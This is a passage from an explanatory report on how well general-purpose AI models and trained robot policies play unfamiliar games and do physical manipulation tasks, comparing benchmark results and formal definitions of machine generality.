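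This process produced 568 games and 307 hours of recorded play. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the recordings, giving more weight to actions that came just before progress. They kept 50 games out of training as a test called PlayerBench, and they also tested on GameWorld, which shares no games with their collection.

| Player | GameWorld progress | GameWorld success | PlayerBench progress | PlayerBench success |
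|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (one person) | 82.6% | 77.1% | – | – |
| Novice (one person) | 64.1% | 55.3% | – | – |
| First-time players (15 people) | – | – | 69.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69.2% | 49.4% | 60.4% | 36.2% |
| Game2Player-9B | 53.1% | 29.4% | 31.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (before training) | 30.0% | 13.5% | 14.3% | 5.2% |

Game2Player's training roughly doubled the small model's scores in games it had never played, which is much better transfer than expected from the previous experiments. Part of the improvement came from better timing. In the platform game *Give Up*, the distance a character jumps depends on how long the player holds a key. The smaller 4-billion-weight version of Game2Player specified how long to hold the key for 47% of its key presses, up from 1% before training, and its progress rose from 12.3% to 92.5%. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that interface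 skills carry over most widely.

GPT-6.1 Terra made the most progress on GameWorld of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested. It made more progress than the human novice but completed fewer tasks, and it was well behind the expert. Its lead over the novice is weak evidence because there was only one person in each role. The 15 first-time players on PlayerBench are a better reference. They beat every model on both measures, even though they played in real time while the game paused for the models.

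General-purpose models have clearly improved at playing games since Gemini Pro scored 7.0% on SIMA 2's training tasks in 2025. The tests are too different to compare directly, since SIMA 2's were mostly commercial 3D games and GameWorld's are browser games. Still, the claim that skilled control has to be taught separately now looks too strong for simpler games that pause.

The pause also matters a great deal for Game2Player. Its 53.1% depended on the model writing out its reasoning before each action. With reasoning switched off, training raised the same model's GameWorld progress only from 28.7% to 33.9%.

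### Games that keep running

Ouyang and colleagues paused GameWorld so that scores would reflect the quality of decisions rather than their speed. Pausing helps researchers find out why an agent fails, but most action games keep running while a player thinks, so a good decision can come too late.

Gamer's developers measured the effect on four public benchmarks, and Luo and colleagues report the results. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) made the same comparison on GameWorld for models designed to choose actions quickly, usually within about a second. The table shows the average scores.

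| Model | Test | Paused | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Four benchmarks | 52.1 | 17.6 |
| Gamer (8 billion weights, pretraining only) | Four benchmarks | 33.9 | 29.5 |
| d3 | GameWorld | 40.9 | 34.2 |
| OneJev-27B | GameWorld | 39.8 | 38.2 |
| OneJev-9B | GameWorld | 32.2 | 35.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol lost about two-thirds of its score and fell from well ahead of Gamer to well behind it. The fast models lost much less. The small changes for the two OneJev models could be due to chance.

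*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal on RealtimeBench, which covers six types of game, including *Snake*, *Tetris* and *Mario*. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds to respond, while Jev, a model designed for fast decisions, took about half a second. With the games paused, GPT-6.1 Sol did better than Jev in five of the six types. With the games running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

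Even Jev could be too slow. In *Snake*, the snake moved one square every 667 milliseconds, and in one game Jev took 824 milliseconds to respond. Turning left was safe when the model saw the board, but by the time the command arrived, the snake had moved down a square and the turn killed it.

Speed was not enough for good play, however. No model on RealtimeBench averaged more than 16.62, where 100 stands for a demanding target such as clearing 260 lines in *Tetris*. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) studied a small, fast model that had learned from a better player. Its losses in real time came about equally from delay and from poorer decisions in situations that its own earlier actions had created. The poorer decisions look like the compounding errors of behaviour cloning, and a faster computer wouldn't fix them.

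A real-time score also depends on the hardware and software that run the model. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a separate project despite its similar name, therefore advances the game by a fixed amount for each token a model generates. This still penalises long deliberation, but faster chips don't raise the score.

A slow model can also be used between attempts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures and write instructions for Jev, which raised its average from 13.51 to 24.19. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a program to play each GameWorld task and revised it after watching the result. With the games running in real time, the programs averaged 47.8% progress, compared with 30.9% for a small model that chose actions directly.

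That comparison favours the programs, since it uses their best result from up to eight one-minute attempts, while the small model had a single three-minute episode. But it suggests that a broad system can become competent in a different way, by writing a specialist program for each game.

Luo and colleagues describe a more ambitious case in *Minecraft*. Four agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model wrote 2,783 programs and defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in about 27 hours. This was a single run on easy difficulty. The programs controlled the players through software commands, so the agents didn't have to master the keyboard and mouse.

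### Learning unfamiliar rules in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can play a new game without written instructions. In its abstract, turn-based environments, the agent has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal and then reach it. The game doesn't change between turns, so the agent can take as long as it needs to choose each action.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced a benchmark of games in which people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so the software around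 a model can greatly affect its score on the same games.

These scores are the strongest evidence so far that a general-purpose model can learn an unfamiliar game as it plays. The failures on RealtimeBench have a different cause, the difficulty of choosing good actions in time. Most of its games are well known, and the model receives a text description of the current state and a list of legal actions. The real-time results come from earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they don't measure how well GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would play a game that keeps running.

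## Robot policies and the gap between many tasks and dependable work

A game can restart after a bad move, but a robot that drops a glass has to deal with the broken pieces. Physical jobs also tend to have many steps, and failing at one can make the rest impossible.

Suppose a job has 20 steps, such as putting away 20 dishes. If a robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and the steps succeed or fail independently, its chance of finishing the job is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. To finish 95% of its jobs, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time.

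Recovering from mistakes can make a robot much more reliable. If the 95% robot notices every failure and can retry the step once, its chance of getting past each step rises to 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%, and it finishes about 95% of its jobs. But retrying doesn't help if the robot misses the failure or has already broken the dish.

### From camera images to motor commands

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, takes camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and outputs motor commands. Its developers start with a network already trained on images and text, which can distinguish a mug from a bowl. They then train it on robot demonstrations by behaviour cloning, as Gato's developers did, but by then the network has already learned far more about objects and language than Gato had at the start of its training.

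Most recent VLAs output a short *chunk* of future commands at once. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) used π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, with chunks of 50 control steps, or two seconds of motion at 25 steps a second. Chunks let a fairly slow network control a fast arm, because the network only has to run once per chunk. But the robot is acting on an old image while it carries out the chunk. If a bottle starts to tip over half a second in, the policy can't react until it receives a new image. Developers can shorten this delay by executing only the first part of each chunk.

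Early VLAs produced their commands one number at a time, much as a language model produces words. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, added a separate "action expert" that generates the whole chunk of commands by *flow matching*. This method helps when there are several good ways to do something. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup from the left and half from the right, a network trained to output the average movement would drive the gripper into the cup.

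Flow matching trains the network to turn random noise into a plausible chunk. For each training example, the developers mix the demonstrated chunk with noise:

A_τ = (1 − τ) × ε + τ × A

Here A is the demonstrated chunk, for example 50 steps of 14 numbers each for a robot with two arms. ε is a chunk of random numbers of the same size, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. At τ = 0 the mixture is all noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The network then learns by reducing

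loss = average of ‖v(A_τ, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

where o is the observation (the images, instruction and joint positions) and v is the network's output, a direction in which to move the mixture. The correct direction is A − ε, which leads from the noise to the demonstration. The double bars and the square mean that we square the error for every number in the chunk and add up the results. The average runs over demonstrations, random noise and values of τ.

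For example, a single command might have a demonstrated value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4. At τ = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the direction the model should learn is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Moving from −0.1 at that rate for the remaining 0.75 of the interval gives 0.8, the demonstrated command.

When the robot acts, the policy starts from fresh noise and, with no demonstration to aim for, follows the network's directions in small steps, perhaps ten of size 0.1, until it has a complete chunk of actions. Different noise can lead to different chunks, so the arm may go left around the cup on one attempt and right on the next. But the loss still measures resemblance to a demonstrator, so errors can compound as in other behaviour cloning.

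*World-action models* start from a network that generates video instead of one that interprets images and text. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is appealing because video generators have already learned how scenes change over time, and because videos are plentiful while robot recordings are scarce. The model predicts the coming images and the actions. In controlled experiments, pretraining on recordings of people and robots mainly improved performance outside the domain of the final training data, with smaller gains on tasks within it.

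### Pooling data from many robots

In 2022, Google researchers built SayCan, a system that used a language model to plan for a robot. The model could work out that cleaning up a spill requires a rag, but other software had to make the robot pick it up (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). RT-1, from the same year, was a small transformer that learned to output motor commands from demonstrations on Google's own robots. A year later, the researchers built RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), by training existing vision-language models on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 handled new situations fairly well, but its largest version had 55 billion weights, ran on four AI chips outside the robot and could issue only one to three commands a second.

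All this data came from one company's robots. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project pooled demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot at many laboratories and retrained both networks on the mixture. In laboratories with little data of their own, the smaller network succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods those laboratories had been using. On robots that already had large datasets, it did no better than the same network trained on each robot's data alone, but the much larger RT-2 had enough capacity to benefit from the pooled data. In 2024, Octo and OpenVLA, which has 7 billion weights, also used the pooled data, and their developers released the weights so that other laboratories could fine-tune them.

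### From 64% to 99%

The highest success rates for robot policies come from Generalist, a company that trains its models mostly on recordings of people's hands at work. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation. The company found that the model's prediction error after fine-tuning followed a power law:

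L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results for a particular task. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would reduce the error by about 7%.

This formula predicts how closely the model matches recorded actions. Gato's developers had found that a similar measure predicted performance poorly, so Generalist also tested real robots in blind comparisons, where more pretraining led to more successes. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, still required more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

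GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with over half a million hours of pretraining data. According to Generalist, fine-tuning it for a task takes only about one hour of robot data. The company compared it with GEN-0 and with an untrained network of GEN-0's design, both fine-tuned on the same tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
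| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The widely repeated rise from 64% to 99% is the average over these three tasks. The improvement is remarkable, and the first column is strong evidence that much of the skill came from pretraining. GEN-1 was also faster, folding a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0 and π0.

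The long unbroken runs that Generalist filmed help check the 99% figure. GEN-1 folded more than 200 boxes in a row without help. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would manage 200 in a row about 13% of the time. In another run, GEN-1 packed blocks 1,800 times in a row, which would be practically impossible at 99%, so its true rate on that task must be higher. A company can choose which run to publish, so these calculations probably overstate the robot's reliability somewhat. But a policy that fails once in 20 attempts would not produce 1,800 straight successes, however many runs the company had to choose from.

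GEN-1 achieved each result after being adapted to a single task, as the humanoid walking policy in the first section did for its best scores. Generalist states that some tasks did not reach 99% success, and that some jobs would need higher success rates or speeds. If a policy has an independent 99% chance of folding each box correctly, it would still fail at least once in about 18% of 20-box batches.

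### Learning from a single demonstration

GEN-1.5, from August 2026, needs far less preparation for a new task. A person performs the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, and the recording goes into the model's 30-second context. The robot then attempts the task with no further training. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% over ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Gato's developers had tried to teach new tasks in much the same way and saw no clear gain.

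A small amount of fine-tuning helps considerably. After one weight update on a minute of data, the model succeeded 66.5% of the time on a held-out task. Ten updates on five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) raised the ten-task average to 83%, while changing the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, was cautiously optimistic about Generalist's results, according to Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, but he pointed out that one demonstration may be enough only if the new task is close to something in the pretraining data. Opening an unfamiliar jar is in one sense a new task, but a model trained on recordings of people opening thousands of jars has little left to learn. Generalist did not design its pretraining data around the test tasks, but the data includes recordings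 of millions of activities, so it would be hard to find a simple household task that resembles none of them.

GEN-1.5 shows some ability to recover and improvise. After fine-tuning on demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana as a brush. When given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. It could also perform two separately demonstrated tasks in a row, adding the movements needed to get from one to the other. These are good signs for longer jobs, but the success rates are far too low. At a 59% success rate per step, a two-step job would succeed about 35% of the time and a five-step job about 7%.

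Other companies make broader claims with less evidence. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduces Dream-1, a world-action model that the company offers for two-armed robots it was never trained on. Clips show the model folding shirts, hanging mugs and controlling an 18-year-old research robot. Because the company picked the clips, they are good evidence of breadth but not of how often the model succeeds.

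### Independent tests on harder tasks

Developers usually choose the tasks and set up the robot when they test their own policies. Shared benchmarks remove some of that control. In RoboArena, for example, people at several laboratories compare pairs of policies on real robots without knowing which policy is which. These comparisons produce a ranking, but even the top-ranked policy may be unreliable.

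*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates directly. It trained 30 policies on the benchmark's own demonstrations and tested them on 42 simulated tasks with a two-armed robot. It also tested ten of the policies on 18 real tasks, divided among three kinds of robot, with ten attempts per task. The table shows average success rates for some of the policies and for expert human operators who controlled the same robots remotely.

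| Controller | Simulated tasks | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 76.0% | 100% |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| X-VLA | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| π0 (Physical Intelligence) | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 1.1% | 7.2% |

π0.5 was the best policy on the real robots, and it completed 23 of 180 attempts. Human operators completed every one with the same hardware, so the robots were physically capable of the work. The operators had over 1,500 hours of practice each and had helped collect the training data, which makes them a demanding reference, but an ordinary person would presumably also have done far better than 12.8%.

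Success again varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. π0.5 stacked bowls in six of ten attempts and stood bottles upright in five, but it never plugged in a charger. It often completed part of a task, and with partial credit its average on the real tasks was 22.9 out of 100. A half-finished task still leaves work for a person, sometimes more than if the robot had not started.

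These results don't contradict Generalist's. GEN-1 was not among the tested policies, and folding the same type of box all day is very different from doing the varied tasks in RoboDojo. Generalist could also tune its system for each task, while Chen and colleagues used the same procedure for every policy, which may not have suited all of them. Current robot policies could therefore become dependable at particular jobs and still fail at most of the jobs on a varied list.

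The policies did much worse when their surroundings changed. On 12 of the simulated tasks, Chen and colleagues compared the standard scene with versions that had different backgrounds and lighting and up to 25 extra objects on the table. The score of π0.5 fell from 20.9 to 5.8, and that of Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, the best policy overall in simulation, fell from 22.0 to 1.6.

The policies had even more trouble with instructions. On tasks that required interpreting open-ended language or a picture, the best policy, π0.5, had a success rate of 1.7%. All of these policies start with some ability to process language or images, but apparently they had learned to associate familiar instructions with familiar movements. A robot needs both to understand a new instruction and to know how to carry it out, which are separate skills.

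Chen and colleagues also saw why policies often don't try again after a mistake. When a policy failed to line up a key with a lock, it often made the insertion movement anyway, following the usual order of steps in the demonstrations without checking whether the previous step had worked. In the 20-step example, such a robot would gain nothing from the chance to retry, even if every mistake were harmless.

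Broad training can be useful even when the resulting policies score poorly on a hard benchmark. The Toyota Research Institute's controlled study compared policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on one. After fine-tuning, the pretrained policies were generally more successful and coped better with changed conditions. They could also learn new tasks from a fraction of the data. As with GEN-1, breadth helped mainly by preparing the policies for a particular task.

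### A language model takes the controls

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that was surprisingly good at controlling robots. Williams describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth attempt was impressive. Earlier language models had mostly given high-level instructions to a separate robot policy, but Astra could specify exactly where the gripper should go.

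Only two months earlier, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Claude plays robotics* that the models available to them at Anthropic found it very difficult to control robots directly. On a standard set of simulated kitchen tasks, the best model succeeded 5.5% of the time and several never succeeded. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when the researchers gave it a cursor that it could move over the camera image to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. The model was evidently better at planning the tasks than at judging distances.

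Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested Astra on all 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks, 50 times each. Astra received camera images and the positions of the arms, and chose a target for one or both grippers. Ordinary motion-planning software computed the movements to reach it. With no robot-specific training for the test, Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 trained policies then on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, using the same software, succeeded in 0.9%.

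Astra's strengths were almost the reverse of those of DM0.5, the best trained policy:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Changed surroundings | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra solved 40% of the tasks that involved completing an equation with blocks, while no trained policy solved any. But Astra almost never built a tower, and the best trained policy built one 79% of the time. In one attempt, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

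The contest wasn't entirely equal. Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained policies did not get, but those policies had learned from demonstrations of the tasks. Neither advantage would explain such a lopsided pattern. A general-purpose model has a broad understanding of what people want, and training on robot data teaches a policy how to handle objects.

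Part of Astra's weakness came from the software around it. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and changed this software step by step. They let Astra see its whole history instead of only the latest two sets of images, and stopped each movement after 0.8 seconds so it could look again. They also added depth estimates and let Astra run code to calculate positions. Its average score, which includes partial credit, rose from 29.7 to 50.3, and its success rate reached 43.3%. The depth estimates were especially useful. In a sample of 42 attempts, the number of times the gripper closed on nothing fell from 41 to 16.

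The final score of 43.3% is probably a little optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose the changes using the same 111 episodes on which they reported it. The improvement is still far too large to dismiss. The precision score more than doubled without any change to the model's weights, so poor equipment partly explains the 4% success rate in the first tests.

Demonstrations were very useful to GEN-1.5 but didn't always help Astra. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one example of each task, recorded with the objects arranged differently. On 340 matched attempts, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written description of the movements. Astra may have copied positions that no longer fitted the scene. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, a broader evaluation, found that Astra could adapt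 its strategy from demonstrations, but that the benefit depended on how the researchers presented them.

The same evaluation, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), found that Astra could use readings from touch sensors to correct its movements.

Tests on real robots have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues stopped theirs because Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements and damaged hardware, though nobody was hurt. In the Apple study from the first section, general-purpose models succeeded in nearly all their real-world trials. The two teams used different tasks, robots and control software, and the *JustRUA* experiments suggest that the software alone can make a large difference. A buyer would want to know how the whole system performs, which is hard to judge from the model's name.

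### What the fast controller still does

Even when a language model controls a robot "directly", other software handles much of the movement. In the RoboDojo tests, Astra chose where the gripper should go, and a motion planner worked out the path for every joint. In *VICTR* (2026), researchers let Astra control real arms. Astra first wrote its own program to send the arms 30 targets a second and stop them in an emergency. It always identified the right objects, but physical execution still limited its performance.

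The main reason for this division of labour is speed. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the models would have to become at least 200 times faster. The researchers paused the simulation while the model generated its output, as in GameWorld, but a physical robot can't be paused while it is falling.

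The Galbot Team had the same problem with Astra. A simulated 30-second run over an obstacle course took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each, for a total wait of nearly three hours. Astra never reached the goal in five attempts. Delay matters less for a fixed arm, which can usually hold still while the model computes. Slow control can therefore work for some jobs, but not for catching a rolling egg or picking things off a moving conveyor belt.

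Cost is another obstacle. Wang and colleagues' best version of Astra cost at least $12.53 per episode, and an episode contains at most 20 seconds of robot motion. Dream Labs advertises its model from $3 an hour. Prices for general-purpose models tend to fall quickly, so this gap may not last, but for now it would be hard to justify using Astra for household chores such as loading a dishwasher.

One compromise is to let a trained policy make most of the movements while a language model supervises. Berman and colleagues tried this with a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct. The language model could accept, change or replace each action that MolmoAct proposed. On familiar tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models interfered too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, the strongest language models sometimes succeeded.

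Astra did better supervising π0.5 than working alone. On ten RoboDojo tasks with five attempts each, the Galbot Team found that Astra succeeded 26% of the time alone and 48% of the time with π0.5. Published results for π0.5 alone work out to about 16% on the same mix of tasks. In the combined system, π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the control steps, and Astra replaced or corrected the rest. The combined system succeeded on every attempt at folding clothes.

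Adding a trained policy doesn't always help. On ten simpler tasks from the RoboLab benchmark, mostly picking up objects with one arm and putting them somewhere, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts by itself and 46 of 50 with π0.5. The difference could be chance. But π0.5, which had no training on these tasks, succeeded in only 18 attempts, so it could add little to a supervisor that already succeeded almost every time.

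A supervisor may help most by having the robot try again after a failure. The Galbot Team also tested robot hands with fingers on ten tasks, where π0.5 alone scored 44.2 out of 100, Astra alone scored 16.6, and the two together scored 61.6. Astra made only 12% of the combined system's movements. It most often intervened after missed grasps, dropped objects and failed placements, the kind of failures that trained policies often don't stop to correct. But it didn't always detect a failure. In one attempt to stand an egg upright, Astra reported the task complete while the egg was still lying on its side.

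## What definitions of generality say about these systems

GPT-6 Astra could follow unfamiliar instructions but almost never built a tower, while the best trained robot policy built towers well but handled instructions poorly. Whether either is general depends on the definition. Gato is a useful test of these definitions because it performs many tasks with only modest skill. If a definition gives an odd result for a broad but weak agent, it helps to know which part of the definition is responsible.

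### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

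Suppose that only three environments existed, and compare a perfect specialist with a generalist that earns 30% of the possible reward everywhere:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.250 | 0.131 |

The specialist scores nearly twice as much as the generalist, though it fails completely in two of the three environments. A worse specialist that earned 0.525 in A and nothing elsewhere would tie with the generalist. Because the formula combines breadth and competence in one sum, we can't tell from the total which of them produced it. If the perfect specialist's only environment were C, it would score 0.0625, which is less than the generalist's score.

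Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned the most reward after each observation. The simple program scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments, while Deep Blue's skill at chess adds very little to its total score because chess is so complex. This seems reasonable because, as they point out, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

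Gato would do badly too. An Atari cartridge typically held a few kilobytes of code, or tens of thousands of bits. Even if the shortest description of each of Gato's tasks were only 1,000 bits long, each task would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and all 604 together would add practically nothing. Almost all of Gato's score would have to come from tiny environments it never trained on. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from the one before. A table-keeping program that also takes the previous step into account soon learns to alternate. Gato doesn't receive rewards as input and its weights don't change while it acts, so it couldn't find out what earns reward and would probably do about as well as chance.

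This verdict puts Gato below a lookup table. That is defensible if intelligence means picking up patterns from scratch, but it is of almost no use for assessing an agent that plays Atari and stacks blocks. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the related objection that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

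The complexity of an environment also depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to describe it. On a machine with 51 Atari games built in, each game would take only a few bits to describe, and Gato would look much more intelligent. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any policy a computer can run, some choice of machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their construction gives disproportionate weight to an environment that permanently stops giving rewards once the agent departs from that policy. They conclude that the score is entirely subjective. Nobody can calculate it exactly either, because no program can find K for every environment.

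### Success up to a level of difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, keep apart the two things that Legg and Hutter's sum combines. They start from ψ(h), an agent's average success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and calculate

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2 ∫ h × ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

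generality Γ = 1 / S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread is zero if the agent succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and at none beyond it, which makes generality infinite. Because infinite scores are awkward to compare, a rescaled version of generality runs from −1 to 1.

Here are three invented agents with the same capability, on tasks whose difficulty runs from 0 to 10:

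| Agent | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds up to difficulty 2, never above it | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Succeeds 20% of the time at every difficulty | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Always succeeds above difficulty 8, never below it | 2 | 5.7 | −1 |

An agent that can do only the easiest fifth of the tasks is fully general by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure. They intend the measure to allow for a general system that isn't very intelligent, such as an assistant that does a wide range of simple things. A fully general agent is also predictable, because if it can do one task, it can do any easier one.

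An agent can therefore be weak at everything and still count as general, but only if it fails mainly on the harder tasks. The even agent in the earlier comparison, which succeeded in 60% of its attempts at every task, would get a rescaled generality of 0 if those tasks ranged evenly from trivial to hard, because its failures would be unrelated to difficulty.

Gato probably falls well short of full generality on this measure, which is lower for systems that fail easy tasks while managing harder ones. It did fairly well in Sokoban, which requires planning, but couldn't caption a photograph consistently. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found the same pattern in programs that continue sequences of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions could solve some difficult sequences but missed simple patterns of other kinds, which made them less general than most people.

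We can't be more definite about Gato without a scale of difficulty that covers all its tasks, and nobody has one. Describing a photograph is easy for a person and hard for a simple program, while Pong is arguably hard for a person and easy for the program. Where tasks have no natural measure of difficulty, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues derive one from how other agents perform. By one such method, 23 AI systems and a human reference had an average generality of 0.83 on 45 Atari games. Most Atari systems of that period trained a new network for each game, so this score presumably reflects how evenly the learning algorithms performed across games, not the breadth of any one network.

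### Learning new skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill at all. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a developer can produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that can't handle anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, relative to what it already knew and how much experience it needed. In simplified form, the formula is

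intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected D / (P + E)]

Here "value" is how much we care about the task, and "skill" is the level the system has to reach. P is *priors*, the share of a good solution already built into the system before training. E is *experience*, the amount of relevant and new information the system receives during training. D is *generalisation difficulty*, the share of the solution still missing given both the initial system and the simplest program that succeeds on the training examples. Chollet defines all three using program lengths, so, like Legg and Hutter's K, they can't be calculated exactly.

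Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with D = 0.5, and both start with P = 0.2, but the first needs E = 0.2 and the second needs E = 0.8. Then D / (P + E) is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 for the first and 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 for the second, so the faster learner gets 2.5 times as much credit for the same skill.

By this definition, Gato's 604 tasks count for very little. The finished network already contains whatever solutions it has for them, so P is large and D is close to zero. Chollet says explicitly that a system that can perform a task from the start scores poorly on it. Training Gato on another thousand tasks and testing it on the same thousand wouldn't raise its score.

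Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, and his measure applies to the learner. The finished Gato is a skill program because its weights no longer change. The learner is the procedure that trained it, including all the recordings it trained on, so E is enormous.

We could instead treat the pretrained network as the starting point and fine-tuning as the learning. Gato then looks better, since it learned to stack blue blocks on green ones from a few hours of demonstrations. But earlier practice on similar tasks, such as stacking red on blue, raises P and lowers D, so the more that practice prepares Gato for a new task, the less credit it gets for learning it.

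This is a sensible measure of intelligence because it prevents developers from getting a high score just by adding training data, but it is a poor guide to usefulness. Someone who wants a robot to fold boxes cares how well it folds them and doesn't mind if it needed half a million hours of practice.

Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a single scale for all possible environments. He argues that human intelligence is specialised, and that any measure has to be tied to a chosen range of tasks. For example, people are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a few points, but worse than a very simple algorithm at finding the longest.

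### How agents and people learn unfamiliar games

New games are a natural way to test Chollet's idea. *Learn2Play Bench* uses 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players made five attempts at most games and ten at the hardest. Between 21 and 30 recruited college students also played each game. In the table, 100 is the best result known or estimated to be possible, and "gain" is the improvement from the early attempts to the late ones.

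| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory between attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
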